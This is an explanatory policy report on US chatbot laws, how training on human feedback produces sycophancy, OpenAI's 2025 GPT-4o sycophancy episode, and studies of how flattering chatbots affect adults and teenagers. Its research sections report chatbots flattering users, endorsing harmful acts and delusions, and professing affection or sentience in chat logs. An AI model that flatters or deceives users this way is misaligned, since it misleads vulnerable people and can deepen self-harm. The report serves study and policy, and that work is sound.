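# Policy remedies for harms from AI chatbots: sycophancy, young users and company liability

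## Chatbots, the harms attributed to them, and where law can act

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in writing or aloud. Early chatbots picked from replies that a company had written in advance. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive, and they write a new reply each time. The company cannot approve each reply before the user sees it, but it can shape the program, decide who may use it and prepare for conversations that go badly. Families have blamed chatbots for deaths and other injuries, and US lawmakers have responded with many rules since 2025.

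General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, help with many tasks, from homework to computer code. A companion chatbot simulates an ongoing personal relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or confidant, either because a company designed it to or because people use it that way. Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI "characters", is the companion product that appears most often below. The two categories overlap, since someone can confide in ChatGPT every night for months. The same product may be a homework aid for one teenager and a companion for another.

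The operator is the organisation that makes a chatbot available to users, whoever built the underlying model. OpenAI builds its models and also operates ChatGPT. If a small firm licenses a model from OpenAI and sells it as a virtual friend, that firm is the operator. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) surveyed twelve state laws and found that all of them put the duties on the operator. That gives an injured user an obvious company to pursue, but it can also put the burden on a firm that knows little about the model. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns the firm's business clients that companies licensing a chatbot may have limited knowledge of its design and limited control over it.

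### The harms that users and families allege

Complaints and proposed laws describe five main kinds of harm:

- A chatbot encourages self-harm, or helps a user who is already thinking about suicide to plan it.
- A chatbot draws a child into sexual conversation or role-play.
- A user comes to depend on a chatbot emotionally and withdraws from other people.
- A chatbot agrees with a user's delusions and builds on them, so that the false beliefs harden.
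- A chatbot passes itself off as a therapist, doctor or lawyer, and the user trusts its advice accordingly.

NPR counted at least 75 US lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, 2026). The family of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, sued over his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and the family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana began using Character.AI at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Montoya told NPR that the logs on Juliana's phone showed chatbots pressing sexual conversation on her after she asked them to stop.

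Some of the cases involve adults. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide at 36, and his family alleges that Gemini, with which he had developed a relationship, also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

Character.AI settled several claims in January 2026, including those of the Setzer and Montoya families. A settlement ends a case without any finding about what caused a death. The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of injuries, because it depends on who suspects a chatbot, finds a lawyer and has the chat logs.

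### Who makes the rules, and how many there are

State legislatures have written nearly all of the US law on chatbots. Congress could set national rules, but in September 2026 NPR found no federal statute governing AI systems or their developers, and the White House had said in June that it did not want to burden the industry with regulation. Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue companies on the public's behalf. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices across the country. Courts hear injured people's claims and interpret unclear statutes.

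By November 2026, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, put the year's total at nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. In March the think tank had counted 98 bills in 34 states, 53 percent of them introduced by Democrats and 46 percent by Republicans. Its essay on that count, *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), traces many of the provisions to the lawsuits, which allege that humanlike design breeds dependence and that age checks and parental controls are missing.

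Most bills fail, so the number enacted matters more. Five states passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025. The tracker's August 2026 edition (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists sixteen enacted laws in fifteen states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* because they leave out Maine, New Hampshire and Utah and count New York once. In October, after both counts, New York enacted broader limits on how chatbots may behave with children, according to ABC News in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

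Only three of those twelve laws, in New York, California and Hawaii, were in force when Tobey and colleagues wrote. The other nine take effect during 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effects. In Congress, the House had passed a package called the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved two more bills on young people and chatbots, according to Gluck and Fryc's August list.

### From training to injury

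The kind of injury these families describe comes at the end of a series of events, and each legal remedy acts at a particular point in that series.

The sequence starts with training, when developers adjust a model partly by rewarding the replies that people like. This can teach the model sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. The remedies available at this stage are safety testing before release and outside audits, but few statutes apply to training. Gluck and Fryc mark sycophancy as a subject of only one enacted law, Washington's. Laws that address operators may also miss the company that trained the model. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), signed on 29 May, binds anyone who develops a chatbot service and makes it public, or who offers one to consumers.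 A developer that only licenses its model to other firms seems to fit neither description.

Next, a company turns the model into a product. It may add a name and personality, a memory of past conversations, or rewards for coming back. Design duties, which are legal obligations to include or leave out specified features, apply at this stage. Colorado's act, for example, forbids operators to give minors points or rewards that encourage them to keep chatting, and requires measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence.

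Law can next act when a user gets access to a chatbot. Age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range, lets an operator keep children out or give them a more restricted version. Parental controls also apply at this stage. Most of the twelve laws protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods, although Georgia limits this duty according to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features.

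During a conversation, the law can regulate what the chatbot tells the user. All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system. Several also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado also forbids them from posing as other health-care providers, lawyers or dietitians.

All twelve laws require operators to have a crisis protocol, which is the procedure the chatbot must follow when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. This usually means detecting the danger and referring the user to a hotline. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

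After an injury, the law can only compensate and punish. Injured users and families can sue under product liability, the law that holds sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach of the statute. Oregon's statute sets damages at $1,000 per violation. Attorneys general can seek penalties whether or not any family sues.

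Legislators have mostly focused on the later stages of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum observed in March 2026 that most proposals were reactive, and that many would require a chatbot to offer crisis resources after a user expressed distress but none would make it end a risky conversation automatically. Colorado has since taken a step in that direction by requiring a protocol for chatbots to stop engaging when a prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor.

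The pattern is understandable, because a hotline referral is easy to write into a statute and to check, while "emotional dependence" is hard to define and harder to measure. But a referral reaches only the users whose danger the software detects, and it reaches them late. If Google's account of the Gavalas case is right, Gavalas received a referral and died anyway. One case cannot show how often referrals help, but it explains why some lawmakers want duties that apply earlier.

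### Which products the laws cover

These duties apply only to products that meet the statute's definition of a chatbot, and the term has no settled legal meaning. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, sorted the state and federal proposals of early 2026 into eleven approaches to defining it.

The broad laws cover conversational AI systems whether or not they act as companions or keep up a relationship with the user. Colorado's law applies to an AI system that the general public can use and that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* has nearly the same wording. Eichen and Leong also put Iowa and Nebraska in this group, and Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut.

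Other laws cover only companion products, which they define by the chatbot's capability, its behaviour or the company's intent. California's law covers chatbots that can simulate a social relationship, however the company markets them. New York's covers those that retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. The GUARD Act, a proposal in Congress, would cover chatbots that a company designs or markets to simulate emotional relationships.

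Which chatbots a law covers depends heavily on the wording of its definitions. The entries below show how the definitions might apply to two ordinary products, a shop's customer-service bot that handles returns and late parcels, and a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT that remembers past conversations. These are interpretations, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| Definition | Customer-service bot | General-purpose assistant |
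|---|---|---|
| Conversation (Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska) | Outside, through an exemption | Inside on a natural reading, though "primarily" leaves room for argument |
| Capability (California) | Outside, through an exemption | Arguably inside, if it can simulate a relationship |
| Behaviour (New York) | Outside, through an exemption | Depends on whether it raises the user's feelings unprompted |
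| Intent (GUARD Act, proposed) | Outside | Outside, unless the company designs or markets it as a companion |

None of the laws in the table cover the returns bot, but the broad ones would without an exemption, since it is open to the public and simulates conversation. Tobey and colleagues found exceptions for business uses in all twelve laws except Hawaii's. The wording of those exceptions determines whether a shop's bot stays exempt when its conversations go beyond customer service. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), as the bill stood in April 2026, exempted software "primarily designed" for shopping and customer support, so a returns bot would stay exempt even if a lonely customer talked to it all night. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* on an earlier bill for the state's chatbot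 act describes an exemption for software that a business uses "solely" for customer service, and a bot that also chats about the customer's life would have trouble meeting that.

The same Colorado draft was stricter about bots that stick to a narrow topic. It exempted them only if they could not produce sexually explicit material or keep up a dialogue about suicide. Unlike the other exemption, which depended on what the company built the software for, this one depended on what the software could do. This test follows the danger more closely, but it is hard for anything that runs on a large language model to pass, because such a model can talk about almost any subject unless somebody prevents it.

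General-purpose assistants are the harder and more important case. Even in Colorado, an operator could argue that its product primarily writes, searches and calculates, and that conversation is only how users give it instructions. During the bill's passage, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed a separate exemption for some features inside other software, provided that their design does not simulate companionship. NPR reported that some of the laws enacted in 2026 contain language that will exempt most of the most popular chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' reading of the broad statutes. For example, NPR lists Iowa among the states whose bills largely follow California's model, but both legal surveys class its enacted law as broad. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026, which may reduce the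 uncertainty in that state.

A companion-only definition would exclude ChatGPT and Gemini, the general-purpose chatbots at issue in the Raine and Gavalas cases. Broad definitions can include tutoring tools and wellness apps that pose little of the danger, and legislators then write long lists of exemptions for them.

### Sorting chatbots by purpose: the CHAT Act 2.0

One federal proposal tries to avoid that choice by attaching different duties to different uses. The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), a bill from Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim, covers chatbots that exist primarily for education, or primarily to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. It calls all of these "companion AI chatbots", an odd label for a maths tutor. Every operator would have to require an account, ask for the user's age and date of birth, and tell minors at the start of a conversation that the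 chatbot is not human. A minor's account would need a parent's contact details, parental controls and a system for alerting the parent if the child expressed suicidal thoughts. Further duties depend on the tier:

- Tier I covers educational chatbots that cannot offer companionship or create a strong one-sided attachment. They must repeat the disclosure to minors every three hours.
- Tier II covers chatbots for friendship and companionship. They must remind minors every hour that they are not human and suggest a break every 90 minutes, follow a published crisis protocol, and keep no memory of earlier conversations with a minor beyond what compliance requires.
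- Tier III covers chatbots for mental health treatment or support. Minors may use them only under the supervision of a licensed professional, and the operator must run a written risk management programme.

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the act, and injured users could not sue under it themselves. The bill excludes the returns bot by name. It probably also leaves out the general-purpose assistant, because that product's primary purpose is neither teaching nor companionship. The tiers refer to what a chatbot is "marketed, or reasonably used" for, which would give a plaintiff or an attorney general an argument for coverage if large numbers of people used an assistant as a confidant. But a product has to meet the primary-purpose test before any tier applies.

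The tiers also leave a gap. A tutoring chatbot that runs on a large language model can usually act as a friend if a pupil asks it to, which disqualifies it from Tier I. If pupils mostly use it for algebra, it does not belong in Tier II either. As drafted, the bill would subject it to the general duties but not place it in any tier.

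## How sycophancy arises and what it does to users

The usual way to train a chatbot on replies that people like, and so the usual route to sycophancy, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People called raters compare answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developer collects a large number of these choices.
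2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score, and a wider gap between two scores means that raters should prefer the higher one more often.
3. The developer tunes the chatbot to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps it close to its starting behaviour, since a model that pursued the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to score highly.

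Chatbots can learn flattery from raters' choices between answers, without anyone asking for it. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in existing records of such choices that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons. A rater may like the answer that sounds more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and so mark down the correction.

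### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. Raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other:

score gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

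Tuning then trades the score against the penalty. In the ideal solution to that trade-off, which Shapira and colleagues use, tuning multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(score gap / penalty weight). With a penalty weight of 0.1, that comes to:

e^(0.2 / 0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4

If the chatbot agreed half the time before tuning, its odds of agreeing rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1. It now agrees 7.4 times out of 8.4, or 88% of the time.

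The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. With a penalty weight of 1, the same raters would produce a chatbot that agrees 55% of the time, which matches how often they prefer agreement. With the original weight, a chatbot that agreed in only 1% of its answers at the start would rise to about 7%, so a model that strongly favors the correct answer before tuning has some protection. If raters instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the same tuning would produce a chatbot that corrects users 88% of the time.

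Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake higher than correcting it. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong guess. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept only the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

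So training should push a chatbot towards the truth on most of these quiz questions, which had known answers. It probably does less to counter the appeal of a sympathetic reply when a user asks about a quarrel with a partner, because there is no answer key.

In the worked example, a developer could cancel the effect by subtracting 0.2 from the agreeing answer's score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of deduction stops tuning from increasing sycophancy while changing the tuned chatbot as little as possible. They have not tested it, and it requires software that can recognise agreement, which is hard when a soft endorsement looks much like neutrality. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply.

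### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.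 This fits the mechanism above but does not prove it, because OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of the different changes.

Three sets of checks failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it ran before a launch.
- In a trial with a small number of users, the people who got the new version seemed to like it.
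- Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some of them worried more about the change in tone.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Its user trial measured whether people liked the chatbot, and a chatbot that flatters people will score well in any company's trial of that kind.

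The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

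The withdrawal was quick, perhaps partly because the change was sudden and users and staff could compare the new version with last week's. They could not have made that comparison with a chatbot that had flattered everyone equally since its first day.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, the models' rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, taking only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.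 When given statements describing deceit, lawbreaking and other harmful acts, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The advice and harmful-act figures count only the replies that clearly took a side. The median model did so on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so the endorsement rate of nearly half does not apply to the full set.

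The flattery was often hard to spot. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked if they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (average age 38). In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants answered on seven-point scales. The entries below show how much the sycophantic reply changed their answers compared with the critical one.

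| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, though a half-point change after one short conversation is still noticeable. When participants drafted messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

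People nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to come back to it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little commercial reason to fix the problem. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues instead that lawmakers should not take affirmation away, because it is why many people use chatbots. But participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. They liked the flattery partly because they mistook it for an impartial opinion, so their preference is weak evidence that the product serves them well.

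These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. It assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

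The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. Both effects are small. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble. In a separate test with 1,099 people, users blamed the other party in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. This finding is slightly at odds with the *Science* results, although the two teams measured different things.

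The preference for flattery held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Long conversations and delusions

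In that three-week study, the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. The relationships families describe in their lawsuits were longer and more continuous, and researchers have begun to study conversations of that kind.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which a simulated user revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user can become convinced of something false, because a sycophantic chatbot keeps supplying support for whatever the user already leans towards. Limiting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user about sycophancy each reduced the danger in the simulations. Even together they did not remove it once the rate of sycophancy reached 20%, since a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true statements to make. The model shows that users can be at risk without being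 foolish or ill, but it does not measure how often this happens to real users.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people who reported psychological harm. In every user's logs, chatbots professed romantic or strong platonic affection and misrepresented their sentience or abilities. These users came forward because of the harm, so the logs cannot show how many people have similar conversations without being harmed.

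*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the logs of 18 harmed users. Each model received a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or telling users their ideas have grand significance. The percentages below are shares of replies.

| Model | Sycophantic behaviour | Delusional behaviour |
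|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 62.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9% | 12.8% |

Moore and colleagues picked these excerpts because the original chatbots had behaved badly in them. That inflates the first row, makes the second a fairer baseline, and means that none of the figures is a rate for everyday use. The automated judge was also only about 78% accurate when checked against human annotators.

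GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, so companies can reduce these behaviours a good deal, but progress has been uneven. GPT-4o endorsed delusions and professed attachment more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo had. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviour in 27.0% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4.20 did so in 53.4%. A chatbot that does not flatter may also fail to help a user in danger. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest sycophancy score but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

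When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before a conversation excerpt, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The added messages also increased delusional and relationship-building replies but had no clear effect on replies classed as sycophantic. Some of the danger in long conversations therefore seems to come from something other than sycophancy.

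*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots encourage attachment, similarly distinguishes agreeing with a false claim, such as a wrong sum, from pressing for a closer bond than the user wanted. A model can do either without the other, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

### Memory between conversations

Many chatbots now store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how this can happen by giving a model a stored profile that contains a false or extreme belief, then asking an objective question that does not mention the belief. A sycophantic model slants its answer to match the profile, even though the user has not pressured it.

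An assistant's memory can also preserve a correction. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared users whose assistant had gone along with their mistakes with users whose assistant had pushed back. With one memory system, Zep, the pushback cut later sycophancy on moral questions from 24.8% to 15.7%. Sycophancy dropped sharply in all the memory systems when the user had also admitted the error.

Companies could study this on a much larger scale using their own records. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions for them, including whether they have compared single sessions with longer, memory-enabled use in controlled tests, and whether they have tested how sycophancy affects user growth.

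### What the scores measure

Researchers measure sycophancy differently. Shapira and colleagues count agreement with a factual mistake, while Cheng and colleagues count endorsement of a user's conduct. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes cases where a chatbot confirms a memory it does not have. Scores from different tests therefore cannot be used to compare models.

Validating the user can also be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that, among open-source models, 73 to 81% of validating replies were unsafe when the user was delusional, compared with 28 to 38% when the user was distressed but not delusional. For two proprietary models, the rate was below 5% in both cases. A test that only counts validating replies would miss these differences in safety.

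Ambrose argues that "sycophancy" is too vague a term to regulate, since one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them sycophantic. The example is a poor one, because none of the tests above counts courtesy as sycophancy. But the tests differ in what they count, and anyone drafting a law on sycophancy will have to choose between them.

Ambrose also misreports a figure from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), saying that only 9% of the answers from Anthropic's chatbot are sycophantic. The 9% is a share of conversations, not answers, and it covers only those in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users, and used software to pick out about 38,000 of this kind. The figure excludes the other 94%, in which people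 wanted code, facts or something else.

The rate also varied widely by topic. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. Another Claude model graded the conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset by hand.

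Anthropic used the results to write practice scenarios for its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions in a test built from real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic. The two models also differed in many other ways, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

### From small effects to serious injuries

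No study has shown that sycophancy caused a particular death. Most of the experiments lasted one conversation, involved adults, and measured feelings and intentions. Researchers cannot ethically run the most direct experiment, which would assign suicidal people to a chatbot that agrees with them. Chat logs show what a chatbot wrote to someone who later died, but not what that person would have done without it.

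Small average effects do not rule out serious harm either. A drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that everyone felt very slightly worse, or that most people felt no different and a few felt much worse. If a product with hundreds of millions of users badly affected even a very small share of them, it would harm many people.

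## What is known about young users

Most experiments on sycophancy recruited adults, but many of the new legal duties apply only to minors. The evidence about minors comes mainly from surveys, which show fairly well how many children use chatbots and what for, but provide much less evidence of how chatbots affect them.

### How many use chatbots, and for what

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. Teenagers had used them to look for information (57%), for schoolwork (54%) and for fun (47%). According to a summary of Pew's data by the newsletter Ben's Bites, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. Laws that cover only companion chatbots would therefore miss most of what teenagers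 use.

Many users are younger than that. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from a US group that campaigns on children's online safety, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used a chatbot, as had 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Both surveys reached children through parents who belong to survey panels, so they may miss families in which nobody monitors what the child does online.

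Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for company or comfort vary much more. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) gives the highest estimate. The Jed Foundation (2026), a US suicide-prevention charity, surveyed students in 21 schools and districts enrolled in its programmes, which are not a random sample of the country. Gallup surveyed 16 countries, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

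| Survey | Respondents | What the question counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Same survey | Same | Ever used one for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| The Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | Over 5,500 US students | Talk to AI for companionship | Over 10% |
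| Same survey | Same | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |
| Gallup, via Gault | Over 16,000 people, 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The 72% figure is high largely because the survey defined AI companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). It counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. Its examples included chatting about your day and role-playing with characters from a favourite show, so a teenager who had done that once could truthfully say yes. Only 13% used companions daily, according to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are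 using AI companions*.

The Jed Foundation's 60% is imprecise for a different reason, because it covers anyone who used AI when stressed, whatever they used it for. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old who was afraid of failing a chemistry test and kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be fine. He would presumably count, and so might a pupil who was stressed about an essay and wanted help writing it. Gallup's figure includes adults up to age 22.

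How often a child does something is probably a better guide to reliance than whether the child has ever tried it. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 13% of AI users discussed their feelings with AI at least weekly, and 5% did so daily. Asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of all the children surveyed chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. Heavy reliance therefore looks uncommon, but it is more common among lonely children, who would be a concern even without chatbots.

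### Mental-health advice

The most careful figures on how many young people ask AI for advice come from two surveys by researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, and several universities. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1% of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for "advice or help" when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The follow-up, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,009 people in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had done so, or about 8.2 million nationally. A similar share, 19.8%, said they had received counselling from a professional.

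RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes this as a rise of more than 40% in a year. Use very likely did grow, but the two surveys are not directly comparable. The first took place in February and March 2025, only about eight months before the second, and they used different panels. By RAND's description, only the second survey covered feeling stressed, which is common among teenagers.

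Both headline figures include young adults as well as minors. In the first survey, the rate was 22.2% among 18- to 21-year-olds, who made up 37% of the weighted sample. That implies about 8% among 12- to 17-year-olds. The second survey also found more use among the older group, and among people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health.

In the second survey, 63% of those who had sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody. About 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's researchers caution that these ratings may reflect flattery rather than good guidance. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem among adults.

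### Loneliness and distress

Children who use AI more tend to be lonelier and less happy. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users averaged 7.9 on a ten-point happiness scale, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for companionship or emotional support had poorer mental health and more often had a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The headline announcing its full results, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), is accurate but easy to misread as a causal claim. The foundation's head of research told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI.

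An experiment could separate the two, but the best-known one studied adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less.

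That result is weak evidence that heavier use causes harm, because the researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use. Lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier.

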